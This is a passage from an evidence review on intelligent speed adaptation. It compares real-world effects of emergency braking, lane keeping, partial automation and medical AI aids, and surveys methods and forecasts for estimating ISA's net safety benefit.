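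None of these designs does much about people who want to speed. Information may help a little. Road Safety GB's *UK drivers encouraged to use ISA in vehicles* describes a leaflet and animation that made British drivers more likely to say they would use ISA, but the evaluation did not measure how they drove. About 70% of the Americans surveyed were interested in ISA if keeping to the limit earned them a lower insurance premium. Such a discount would appeal most to people who already keep to the limit, unless insurers made it large enough to persuade those who don't.

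Hjälmdahl concluded that ISA could reach its full potential only if drivers came to want to obey the limit or lost the ability to override the system. Removing the override for everyone would be very unpopular and would bring back the overtaking problem. Requiring a stricter system only for repeat offenders is more realistic. In one survey cited by Tate and colleagues, 80% of drivers favoured restrictive ISA for frequent speeders. A court order would also reach the drivers least likely to leave ISA on by choice.

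## Which other imperfect AI aids have improved safety in use?

Automatic emergency braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one in front, even though it sometimes brakes for nothing. Lane keeping prevents far fewer crashes. Nobody has convincingly shown that partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, prevents crashes. In medicine, AI helps doctors find more breast cancers and bowel growths. But wrong suggestions can mislead doctors, and a Polish study suggests that after getting used to AI, they find fewer bowel growths without it than they did before.

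### Automatic emergency braking

Emergency braking uses a camera, radar or both to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver has not reacted. The best evidence comes from *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. PARTS linked manufacturers' records of 98 million vehicles to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states.

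PARTS had no data on how far each car had driven. Like most studies of stability control, it therefore used another kind of crash for comparison, in this case crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. After adjusting for driver age, weather, speed limit, model year and other differences, it estimated that emergency braking cut crashes into the vehicle in front by 49% (95% confidence interval 48 to 50%).

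The records show whether a car had emergency braking but not whether it was switched on, so the estimate includes drivers who turned it off and crashes it failed to prevent. It is therefore close to a net effect for this type of crash. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives separate results for injuries and for versions that also brake for pedestrians and cyclists.

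| Crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear, all | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| Front-to-rear, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| Front-to-rear, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |
| With pedestrians and cyclists, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |
| With pedestrians and cyclists, serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5 to 17.8% |

The pedestrian results are less certain than their intervals suggest. Based on the raw counts in the January study, cars with pedestrian braking had 26% fewer pedestrian crashes, but the adjustments reduced this to 9%. A large adjustment is reasonable because cars with the system are newer and differ in other ways. But the adjustments removed about two thirds of the effect, so a small mistake in them could account for much of what remains, and the interval covers only chance. The 49% reduction in front-to-rear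 crashes is large enough that such a mistake would not eliminate it.

A car that brakes hard may avoid the vehicle in front but get hit by the one behind. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared cars that had early versions of these optional systems with cars of the same models bought without them. Cars with both collision warning and emergency braking hit the vehicle in front 50% less often, but other vehicles hit them from behind 20% more often. If 100 crashes of each kind would have happened without the systems, these figures imply 50 and 120 with them, a net reduction of 30 crashes.

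An increase like that would also distort PARTS's results, because its method assumes that emergency braking does not affect how often a car is hit from behind. If such crashes rose by 20%, the true reduction in striking crashes would be about 39% instead of 49%. NHTSA's *PARTS* describes a check using the cars' actual mileage, which found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% by the usual method, so this distortion is probably small in newer cars. The increase Cicchino found may have come from a fault in early systems, and it should shrink as more of the cars behind get emergency braking too.

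### Does false braking cancel the benefit?

In April 2024, NHTSA escalated an investigation into about 3 million Hondas after owners reported that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. CBT News reports 2,876 complaints, 93 injury incidents and 47 crashes. In January 2025, NHTSA escalated another investigation, into 295,125 Hondas of other models, with 475 reports and three crashes. These figures are allegations, and some drivers who were hit from behind after false braking may never have reported the cause.

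Even so, a rough calculation strongly favours the system. Cicchino estimated that collision warning and emergency braking might have prevented almost a million American rear-end crashes in 2014 if every vehicle had had them. With about 260 million vehicles on the road, that is around 11,500 crashes a year for every 3 million vehicles. If Honda's system was only half as effective, and false braking caused 50 times as many crashes as owners reported, the system would still prevent about 5,750 crashes a year and cause about 2,350 over the several years the complaints cover.

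Drivers also seem to put up with front crash prevention. In a 2018 study, Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS checked the settings of nearly 1,000 cars that owners had brought to American dealers for servicing, and found it turned on in 93% of them. The likely reason, according to Edmunds, is that the system is unobtrusive in normal driving. But in a lawsuit that Honda won in April 2026, several owners said that false braking had made them stop driving their cars altogether, although the Miami Herald (2026) points out that they could have turned the system off with a button.

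Better technology seems to prevent more crashes. PARTS found that the reduction in front-to-rear crashes rose from 46% in cars from 2015–2017 to 52% in cars from 2021–2023. The reduction was smaller for models that had failed a government braking test. Emergency braking was also less effective at preventing crashes into motorcycles, buses and lorries, though the samples were small. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) added that cars with emergency braking made up a larger than average share of the cars in front-to-rear crashes on curves, on wintry roads and among older drivers. This may reflect weaknesses in the sensors, though better sensors can't give tyres more grip on ice.

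### Lane warnings and lane keeping

A lane departure warning beeps or vibrates when the car drifts over a lane marking. Lane keeping also steers the car back. PARTS's January study estimated their effect on crashes in which a single car leaves the road.

| Equipment | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% | −1 to 5% |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5% | 3 to 8% |
| Warning, lane keeping and continuous lane centring | 4% | 1 to 8% |

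The adjustments matter even more for lane keeping. In the raw counts, cars with lane keeping ran off the road 155 times for every 1,000 times another vehicle hit them from behind, compared with 228 times for cars without any lane aid. That is a 32% difference, which fell to 5% after the adjustments.

Lane keeping may do more to prevent serious crashes. In PARTS's injury study, it cut road departures with moderate or worse injuries by 9% (5 to 13%). Scharber (*Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, 2024) estimated a 24% reduction in fatal road departures, but with a wide interval (2 to 42%). A higher figure is unsurprising because she excluded cars that had skidded or swerved to avoid something, which lane keeping can do little about. Some of the effect may also be due to other equipment that tends to come with lane keeping, such as blind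 spot warnings.

Drivers turn off lane aids much more often than emergency braking. Reagan and colleagues checked cars at dealers and found lane systems on in only 51%. Drifting slightly over a line is common and usually harmless, so a lane aid interrupts a driver far more often than emergency braking does. The lane aid may also react when the driver crosses a line on purpose without signalling, for example to give a cyclist more room.

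Drivers switching off lane keeping explains only a little of the gap between it and emergency braking. If lane keeping prevents 5% of road departures when half of drivers leave it on, and those who switch it off are no more likely to crash than the rest, it prevents about 10% among drivers who leave it on. If everyone used it, the benefit would double but remain far below the 49% for emergency braking. A driver who is drunk, or going much too fast for a bend, may leave the road despite a gentle steering correction. Emergency braking can stop the car, or at least slow it a lot, without any help from the driver.

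Warnings can still help. In Cicchino's 2017 study, a collision warning without automatic braking led to 27% fewer crashes in which the equipped car struck another vehicle. A driver distracted by a phone can look up and brake when the alarm sounds, but a driver who has fallen asleep on a country road may have very little time to wake up and steer.

### Partial automation

Partial automation keeps the car in the middle of its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails. It should improve safety, because it could stop dangerous situations from developing. But most cars that have it also have emergency braking and lane keeping, so a fair test measures how much safety it adds beyond those systems.

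*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) used police reports from 17 states and mileage estimates. On motorways and similar roads, Nissan Rogues with partial automation ran into the vehicle in front 26% less often per mile than Rogues with emergency braking alone (95% confidence interval 0 to 45%). They also had 25% fewer lane departure crashes than Rogues with lane keeping alone (0 to 44%).

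These encouraging results may not be due to partial automation, because the Rogues that had it also crashed less on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use it. On those roads, they ran into other vehicles 43% less often and had 31% fewer lane departure crashes. Cicchino suggests that these cars may have had better headlights or that their buyers drove differently. The gap in lane departure crashes was larger at night, which fits the headlight explanation.

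Among BMWs, lane departure crashes on motorways were 11% less common with partial automation than with lane keeping alone, but the interval runs from 32% fewer to 17% more. Earlier studies of insurance claims for Nissans and BMWs also found no extra benefit from partial automation. Claims are an imprecise measure, as IIHS notes, because they don't record the road type or whether the system was on, and they include many low-speed bumps. All these cars date from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems could be better or worse.

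The potential benefit is small in any case. Cicchino calculates that in 2021 only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end or unintended lane departure crashes on interstate motorways. A system that prevented all of these crashes while in use, but was used for half of motorway driving, would cut total crashes by about 3%. Emergency braking would have prevented some of those crashes anyway.

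### Attention after months of partial automation

The main worry about partial automation is that drivers stop watching the road. Reagan and colleagues (2021) filmed volunteers who borrowed a car for a month. By the end of the month, those who had a Volvo with lane centring were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Only ten people drove the Volvo, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but an increase is consistent with other studies Cicchino cites, in which drivers looked away more often and for longer while using partial automation.

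Monitoring drivers helps to some extent. In another IIHS study, published in 2024, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The car reminded them to pay attention when it didn't detect their hands on the wheel. They soon learned to respond quickly enough to stop the reminders from escalating, but many kept doing other things between reminders, so obeying a reminder is a poor measure of attention.

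How a car shares steering with the driver may also affect safety. In some cars the driver can nudge the wheel without switching off the lane centring, while in others any steering turns it off. In a survey of 1,260 owners, those whose lane centring stays on when they steer were 40 to 48% less likely to drive with their hands off the wheel, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. The owners reported their own behaviour, and people who like to steer may choose such cars.

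Inattention has contributed to deaths. Axios reports that in 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that overreliance on Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system played a part in two fatal crashes. Average crash rates would hide this danger. Two crashes can't show that the system increases deaths overall, though, because nobody counts the crashes it prevented.

Unneeded braking has been less harmful than many drivers feared. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation, covering 695,000 Teslas, into sudden slowing on cruise control or Autopilot. The agency and Tesla had received reports of about 25,900 incidents but found no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within three seconds, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. They could do that only because they were paying attention, so the result is little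 evidence of how a distracted driver would cope with a more dangerous error.

### AI in breast screening

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readers. The AI estimated the risk of cancer in each scan, sent the scan to one or two radiologists depending on that risk, and marked suspicious areas for them.

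In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the most important result, the number of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening failed to find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. If AI had caused radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, there should have been more interval cancers. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP) lists the main figures.

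| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

RACGP describes the first row as a 12% lower chance of a cancer diagnosis in the years after screening, which overstates the result. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed what it was designed to show, that AI was not worse by more than a chosen margin, but it did not show that AI was better on this measure. RACGP also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, but this rests on even smaller numbers.

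The evidence that AI finds more cancers at screening is stronger. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* cites earlier results from the trial, in which AI increased cancer detection by 29% and cut radiologists' reading by 44%. The headline is wrong about interval cancers, since there were slightly fewer, not more.

It is less clear how much the extra detection helps the women. Together, these figures imply about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer in the following two years. Some of the remaining extra cancers may be tumours that would have appeared later, and finding those early could save lives. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so treating them would be unnecessary. The interval cancer result can't show how many are of each kind, but later screening rounds should help, because early detection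 would leave fewer cancers to find next time.

MASAI compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it. It didn't test adding AI to the usual two readers for every scan. Still, for a health service short of radiologists, similar or better detection with little more than half the reading is a large gain, even if interval cancers stay the same.

### When the AI is wrong

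In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues studied how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

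| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| A lot | 82% | 46% |

Experience only partly protected radiologists from bad AI suggestions, since even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. The least experienced usually accepted bad suggestions and sometimes rejected good ones. With the mix of suggestions in the last 40 scans, they would score about 62%, below the 70% they would have got by copying every suggestion.

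The experiment does not show how much harm AI does in practice. The radiologists were not deciding about real patients, and choosing the wrong category doesn't always change a woman's care. The figures also don't compare the same scans with and without a suggestion, so they can't give a break-even accuracy. MASAI is better evidence about the overall effect, because its results include every case in which the AI misled a radiologist. Dratsch and colleagues show why a hospital should not assume that radiologists will catch the AI's mistakes.

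### AI in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. AI analyses the video as the doctor works and draws a box around possible growths. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one.

Randomised trials have mostly found that AI clearly increases adenoma detection during colonoscopy. A 2023 meta-analysis by Cesare Hassan and colleagues combined 21 trials with 18,232 patients. Doctors using AI found an adenoma in 44% of patients, compared with 36% without it, a relative increase of 24% (95% confidence interval 16 to 33%). In trials where patients had two examinations in a row, the share of adenomas missed in the first examination was 55% lower with AI.

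But most of the extra adenomas were small, and the number of advanced ones, which are the most likely to become cancer, barely changed. Doctors also removed more harmless growths, about one extra for every five or six patients, and each removal carries a small risk of bleeding. The trials did not follow patients long enough to show whether AI prevents cancer. In an American study of more than 300,000 colonoscopies, Douglas Corley and colleagues found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of a later cancer. But doctors with high rates may be more thorough in every way, so we shouldn't expect the same gain from an AI that mainly helps find small adenomas.

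The benefit may also be smaller outside trials. When Uri Ladabaum and colleagues introduced AI into routine practice at an American centre, with no special effort to change how doctors worked, detection did not improve. Doctors in a trial may pay more attention to the AI's boxes than busy doctors would.

### Do doctors lose skill?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in 2025 by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, examined four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The centres then used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

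| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less attentive or less motivated when working without it. A driver who stops reading speed signs because the dashboard shows the limit would be adapting in the same way.

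The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered detection. The centres' workload rose by about three quarters, from 795 of these examinations in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which left the result much the same, but they could not adjust for everything. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, though a lapse in attention could happen that fast.

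The third row of the table supports these objections. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients (25.3%) than before AI was introduced (28.4%). If the whole fall in detection without AI were due to lost skill, the centres would have found more adenomas had they never installed it. That is hard to reconcile with the trials, whereas a heavier workload or a healthier group of patients would lower both of the later rates. However, the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance, so this evidence isn't decisive.

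If the loss of skill is real, the trials may also overstate how much AI helps, because the same doctors often examine patients in both groups, and regular use of AI could make them worse when they work without it. A better study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year, then test every doctor without it. Until then, the Polish result justifies monitoring doctors' unaided performance, but it is only weak evidence for withdrawing the AI.

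### What the successful aids have in common

| Aid | When does it act? | Does the human keep doing the task? | What does an error cost? | Measured effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Rarely | Yes | A miss usually leaves things as they were. False braking can cause a crash from behind. | 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes (48 to 50%) |
| Lane departure warning | Fairly often | Yes | Annoyance | 2% fewer road departures (−1 to 5%) |
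| Lane keeping | Fairly often | Yes | An unwanted tug at the wheel | 5% fewer road departures (3 to 8%) |
| Partial automation | Continuously | No, the driver supervises | Little if the driver is watching, possibly a fatal crash if not | No convincing benefit beyond emergency braking and lane keeping |
| Mammography AI | On every scan | Yes, but often one radiologist instead of two | A missed cancer or a needless recall | 12% fewer interval cancers (35% fewer to 18% more), with 44% less reading |
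| Colonoscopy AI | Continuously | Yes | A needless removal, or a missed growth if the doctor relies on it | 24% more patients with an adenoma found (16 to 33%), effect on cancer unknown |

The evidence in the table is mixed on whether an aid works best if it acts rarely, leaves the task to the human and makes mistakes that do little harm. Emergency braking fits that description, unlike partial automation. But lane keeping is much closer to emergency braking than to partial automation in all three respects, and its measured effect is only a tenth of emergency braking's. Colonoscopy AI runs continuously and still improves detection. The six aids also differ in many other ways, so the table can't be used to separate the effects of these features. The first two tend to go together, because an aid that steers all the time leaves the driver with less to do.

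Comparisons within one kind of aid are more informative. The best-supported finding is that aids that act prevent more crashes than aids that only warn. In Cicchino's study, collision warning alone reduced crashes in which the equipped car struck another vehicle by 27%, while warning combined with automatic braking reduced them by 50%. The cars were not randomly assigned, but differences between buyers are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Lane keeping also did better than lane warning alone, although the uncertainty intervals for the two estimates overlap.

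In cars that have both kinds of help, the continuous kind seems to add little. In PARTS's data, lane keeping prevented no more road departures with continuous centring than without it, and the BMWs showed no clear difference either. These comparisons can't show that inattention cancelled a benefit, because continuous steering may have had little to add in the first place.

The randomised trials show that AI helps doctors find more cancers and adenomas. Dratsch and colleagues chose which AI suggestions were wrong, so their experiment is good evidence that bad advice leads radiologists into error. The evidence that long use of an aid erodes skill is only suggestive.

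For ISA, the most useful of these findings is that systems that act improve safety more than systems that only warn, since ISA in most new European cars only warns. The closest evidence to a direct test is the IIHS report on Mazda insurance claims, which covered a feature that displays speed limits and other signs. The feature's effect on claims was unclear, either because it does little or because too few of the cars had it.

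## How can the net effect be estimated before deployment?

Researchers can estimate an aid's net effect before launch by working out how many people will have it, how often they will use it, how much safer it makes them and how much of that gain they will lose by adapting. With ISA in 30% of traffic, the illustrative inputs below give a 0.2% to 4.7% reduction in harm. Published forecasts are mostly much higher, at 10 to 50% fewer deaths. Most assume a stricter system than EU law requires, and they include little or no adaptation.

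### From equipped cars to harm prevented

The formula introduced earlier gives the reduction in harm when every car has the aid. A forecast for the first years after launch also needs p, the share of traffic equipped:

reduction in harm = p × u × (a × b − (1 − a) × c − d)

As before, u stands for use, a for accuracy, b for the benefit where the aid is right, c for the harm where it is wrong, and d for the harm from adaptation.

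To estimate b, the forecaster measures how much drivers slow down when the aid has the right limit, then uses a speed-crash model to convert that change in speed into a change in crashes. If correct warnings lower the mean speed by 1.5 km/h, the exponential model predicts about 11% fewer deaths, so b is 0.11.

If drivers in a trial could switch the aid off, their average fall in speed already reflects the driving they did without it. A forecaster who then multiplies that fall by u counts disuse twice and predicts too small a benefit.

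The forecaster should also give more weight to use by dangerous drivers. In the earlier example, where fast drivers mostly switched ISA off, it was on for 68% of driving but prevented only 22 of the 50 injuries it could have prevented, so the right value of u for that region is 0.44 rather than 0.68.

The benefit may not rise in proportion to p. Carsten and Tate (2005), in *Intelligent speed adaptation*, cite simulations of British traffic in which a strict limiter achieved almost its full effect once 60% of vehicles had it, presumably because those vehicles held up the others. Vehicles with only a chime would hold up far fewer. The value of p can also be misleading for two-car crashes. If 30% of cars have ISA, at least one car has it in about 51% of these crashes, but it may not be the car whose speed mattered.

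Missing signs reduce the benefit of a camera-only system. Peiris, Newstead and colleagues (2022) show how to estimate this loss in *Quantifying the Foregone Benefits of Intelligent Speed Assist*. They took speed-related deaths and serious injuries in three Australian states and applied published estimates of how many ISA would prevent. They then estimated how much of that benefit would be lost because there was no sign to read.

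Other driver aids may prevent some of the same crashes as ISA. *Cost and benefit analysis of new vehicle safety technologies* (2024), by the British transport research company TRL, modelled one package with every technology and another with every technology except ISA. The difference between the modelled effects of two such packages is what ISA adds to emergency braking and the other technologies.

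### Kulmala's nine mechanisms

The formula covers only the harm per kilometre driven by the aid's own users. *Ex-ante assessment of the safety effects of intelligent transport systems* (Kulmala, 2010) proposed a broader framework and applied it to twelve vehicle systems. The framework covers how much people travel (exposure), how likely they are to crash, and how bad the consequences are. It requires the assessor to consider adaptation as well as the engineering effect.

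Total harm is the product of exposure (how much people drive), crash risk and harm per crash. Suppose an aid cuts crash risk by 4% and harm per crash by 3%, but also makes driving easier, so people drive 2% more. Total harm then falls by about 5% (1.02 × 0.96 × 0.97 ≈ 0.95). An estimate that ignored the extra driving would have predicted a 7% reduction.

Kulmala lists nine mechanisms through which a system can affect safety. *Safety, mobility and comfort assessment methodologies of intelligent transport systems* (Malone, Silla and colleagues, 2017) explains each one and adapts the list to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The table applies the list to ISA, with invented examples.

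| Mechanism | Example for ISA |
|---|---|
| 1. Direct effect of a system on its user | A driver slows down at the chime, or looks away from the road to see what it means |
| 2. Direct effect of roadside systems | An electronic sign tells drivers that the limit has changed |
| 3. Indirect change in users' behaviour | A driver stops reading speed signs |
| 4. Indirect change in non-users' behaviour | Drivers without ISA copy the slower cars around them |
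| 5. Change in how users and non-users interact | A driver stuck behind a car with ISA follows too closely |
| 6. Change in the amount of travel | A nervous driver makes more trips because ISA makes driving less stressful |
| 7. Change in the type of transport | A commuter who can no longer speed takes the train |
| 8. Change of route | A driver avoids a village because the car enforces its 30 km/h limit |
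| 9. Change in the consequences of a crash | Little effect, since this covers systems such as automatic emergency calls |

In the formula, b and c mostly describe the first mechanism and d describes the third. The formula leaves out mechanisms 4 to 8, some of which could matter. On the London bus routes with ISA, fewer of the surrounding vehicles broke the limit in 20 mph zones. A fuller estimate would add that benefit and subtract any harm from tailgating. There is little evidence on whether ISA changes how much people drive, because the trials mainly measured how they drove.

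Carsten and Tate left lost travel time out of their cost-benefit analysis because the British government treats time saved by speeding as an illegal benefit. That is a defensible way to value time, but a safety forecast still has to consider the lost time, because longer journeys can lead people to choose another route or the train, which have different crash risks.

Forecasters often list indirect effects without putting numbers on them. Hi-Drive's *Effects on Safety* (2026), a European assessment of automated driving, forecasts direct effects with 10, 30 and 50% of the market equipped, but treats potential indirect effects only qualitatively. This is understandable, since nobody can yet observe how people adapt to a product that is not on sale. But leaving an effect out of the total amounts to assuming it is zero. Including a range, even a wide one, would be better.

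### What each method can measure

A driving simulator is the best place to study dangerous errors. Researchers can show a driver a false 5 mph limit on a motorway, or hide a roadworks sign from the system, without risking anyone's life. They can also repeat the same situation with and without the aid, which makes small changes in behaviour easier to detect. But drivers know they can't get hurt, they have nowhere they need to be, and they seldom stay long enough to form habits. A simulator is therefore useful for estimating c but poor for estimating u.

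Counterfactual replay calculates what would have happened in a recorded crash at a lower speed. Doecke, Raftery and colleagues, in *Intelligent Speed Adaptation (ISA)*, did this with event data recorders, which store a car's speed just before a crash. In the earlier example of a child stepping into the road, a replay at 50 km/h instead of 60 would result in a near miss.

Replaying past crashes as if the vehicles had ISA estimates the direct benefit crash by crash, so it doesn't need a general speed-crash model. However, it assumes that the driver would otherwise have behaved the same. It also starts with crashes that happened without ISA, so it can't include any that ISA would cause. For example, it would miss a crash in which a driver who had stopped reading signs after a year with ISA hit a road worker.

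Field trials show how people use an aid on their own journeys, but they are too small to measure its effect on crashes. Participants in the British trials drove 570,661 km (Tate and Carsten, 2008, *Implementation Scenarios*). At the American death rate used earlier, about 0.004 deaths would be expected over that distance. Tate and Carsten note that most such trials will not have a single injury crash, with or without ISA, so researchers have to use a model to estimate how changes in speed affect crashes. Some researchers use near-crashes instead, but a change in near-crashes predicts a change in crashes only if the aid affects both in the same way.

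The British trials began and ended with a month without ISA. If speeding falls when ISA comes on and returns when it goes off, a change of season is unlikely to be the cause. The final month can also show whether drivers have learned to slow down or have lost a skill. Carsten reports in Global Highways' *Analysing intelligent speed adaptation benefits* that participants' speeding returned to its old level in that month even though they still intended to speed less, so trials need to measure how people drive rather than rely on what they say they intend.

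A staged rollout with controls comes closest to measuring the net effect directly. A delivery company could put ISA in 4,000 vans in four batches, six months apart, and choose at random which depots go first. Vans still waiting for the device would be the controls. The comparison would include the effects of errors, disuse and adaptation, so researchers would not need to estimate each one. Because the company would assign whole depots, researchers could also look for effects on nearby traffic. But a rollout can begin only when the product is nearly finished, and company drivers may use ISA more than private owners do.

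None of these methods is enough by itself. A manufacturer could test dangerous errors in a simulator first, then run a field trial to measure use and adaptation, and then launch in stages.

### Looking for adaptation in the right place

A driver held at 50 km/h may take more risks in other ways, and a trial that measures only speed would record an improvement and miss this risk compensation. A trial therefore has to measure behaviour that the aid does not control. For ISA, this includes following distance, the gaps drivers accept at junctions, speed in bends, phone use, how often drivers look at signs, and speed on roads where the system is off.

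A trial should also measure speeds below the limit. Unger and Schubert describe a Finnish trial on icy roads in which ISA recommended a speed below the posted limit. Drivers with ISA still drove faster on average than drivers without it, possibly because the recommended speed was higher than the one they would have chosen. A trial that recorded only how often people broke the limit would have missed this difference.

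Researchers could test for overreliance by hiding a few temporary signs from the system, ideally in a simulator, after drivers have used it for several months. They would then check whether these drivers slow down for the signs less often than drivers who never had ISA. Total speeding is too crude a measure for this because a few missed signs hardly change it.

Drivers' habits can keep changing for more than a year, as they did in Lund, so no fixed length suits every trial. Six months is a sensible minimum, but it is better to measure every two months and stop only when the latest results match the previous ones.

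### The British forecasts

In their 2005 forecast, Carsten and Tate assumed that each 1 km/h fall in mean speed prevents 3% of injury crashes. For a limiter that drivers can't override, they added a further benefit because cars would travel at more similar speeds. They then used Nilsson's exponents to convert the estimated reduction in injury crashes into one for fatal crashes.

Carsten and Tate predicted that advisory ISA would prevent 10% of injury crashes and 18% of fatal ones, and that ISA that limits the car's speed would prevent 20% and 37%. The range for advisory ISA was wide, from 2 to 21% of injury crashes. All of these figures assume that every vehicle has ISA. Carsten and Tate expected reliability close to 100% because their test car's navigation had not failed in three months of road trials. They did not lower their estimates to account for driver adaptation.

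The advisory forecast depended heavily on Carsten and Tate's assumption, based on earlier studies, that advice would close 40% of the gap between drivers' mean speed and the advised speed. Later field trials let them replace many of their assumptions with measurements. On 30 mph roads, drivers exceeded the limit for 37% of their driving without ISA and 34% with a version they could override.

The British trials did not test advisory ISA, so Tate and Carsten used a French trial with 90 participants. On 50 km/h roads in that trial, advisory ISA reduced speeding by only 22% as much as an overridable system did. Tate and Carsten applied this ratio to Britain and estimated that advisory ISA would cut speeding on 30 mph roads from 37% of driving to 36.4%.

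Frank Lai, Carsten and Tate published a revised forecast in 2012. *The Science Behind Intelligent Speed Assistance* (Carsten, 2016) gives British estimates for vehicles with each type of ISA, shown here beside the 2005 figures.

| Type of ISA | Injury crashes prevented, 2005 forecast | Injury crashes prevented, later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 10% | 2.7% |
| Intervening, with override | 10% | 12% |
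| Intervening, no override | 20% | 28.9% |

The later forecast relies on curves like Kloeden's, which tend to exaggerate the effect of speed. This probably helps explain why the figure for a strict limiter rose. The advisory figure still fell by almost three quarters, so the new evidence on behaviour must have had a large effect.

Carsten equates the 28.9% with a 50% fall in fatal crashes. The same conversion gives falls of about 5% for advisory ISA and 23% for intervening ISA that drivers can override. These forecasts are the most relevant to the EU because the advisory version resembles the chime and the overridable version resembles speed control. Both are still likely to be too high, because of the curves and because the maps were made for the trials.

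Tate and Carsten also estimated that, between 2010 and 2070, ISA would reduce fatal crashes nationally by 10% if drivers chose whether to buy it, and by 26% if governments required it and eventually removed the override. Carsten's later figures are 13% and 30%. EU law falls between these scenarios, since it makes ISA compulsory in new cars but lets drivers switch it off indefinitely.

### The European forecasts

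PROSPER, an EU research project that ended in 2006, forecast 19 to 28% fewer deaths if the pace of ISA adoption was left to the market, and 26 to 50% fewer if governments required its use. The ranges cover differences between six countries. Unger and Schubert explain that the market scenario mixed advisory ISA with systems that drivers could switch off, while the government scenario did not allow drivers to switch ISA off.

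The European Commission proposed a fairly strict system in 2018. According to *Intelligent Speed Assistance required as a mandatory safety feature*, the University of Leeds' account of the influence of its research, drivers would have felt the limit through the accelerator and could not have switched ISA off. The Commission's impact assessment estimated a 19% reduction in deaths, based on a TRL study of a system that drivers could override with the accelerator but not turn off.

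The university also writes that its research prevented manufacturers from weakening the law. Manufacturers failed to replace ISA with a simple display, but the final rules are weaker than the proposal because they allow a chime and an off switch. Carsten had told members of the European Parliament that overridable ISA would prevent over four times as many deaths and serious injuries as advisory ISA.

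Jost's often-quoted 20% estimate is for intervening systems that use both a camera and a map, and it is not separately adjusted for drivers who switch them off.

| Forecast | Type of ISA | Use assumed | Fall in deaths or fatal crashes | Does the EU rule match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carsten and Tate | Advisory | All vehicles | 18% | Similar to the chime, but without an off switch or frequent errors |
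| Carsten and Tate | Limiter, no override | All vehicles, all the time | 37% | No |
| Carsten, converted from injury crashes | Advisory | Vehicles with ISA | About 5% | Closest match to the chime |
| Carsten, converted from injury crashes | Intervening, with override | As in the trials | About 23% | Closest match to speed control |
| PROSPER, market scenario | Mixed, can be switched off | Spreads through sales and retrofits | 19–28% | Partly, but the EU requires no retrofits |
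| PROSPER, government scenario | Drivers cannot switch it off | Eventually compulsory | 26–50% | No |
| Commission's impact assessment | Intervening, with override | Drivers cannot switch it off | 19% | No |
| Jost | Cuts engine power | All cars | 20% | Only where manufacturers choose it and drivers leave it on |

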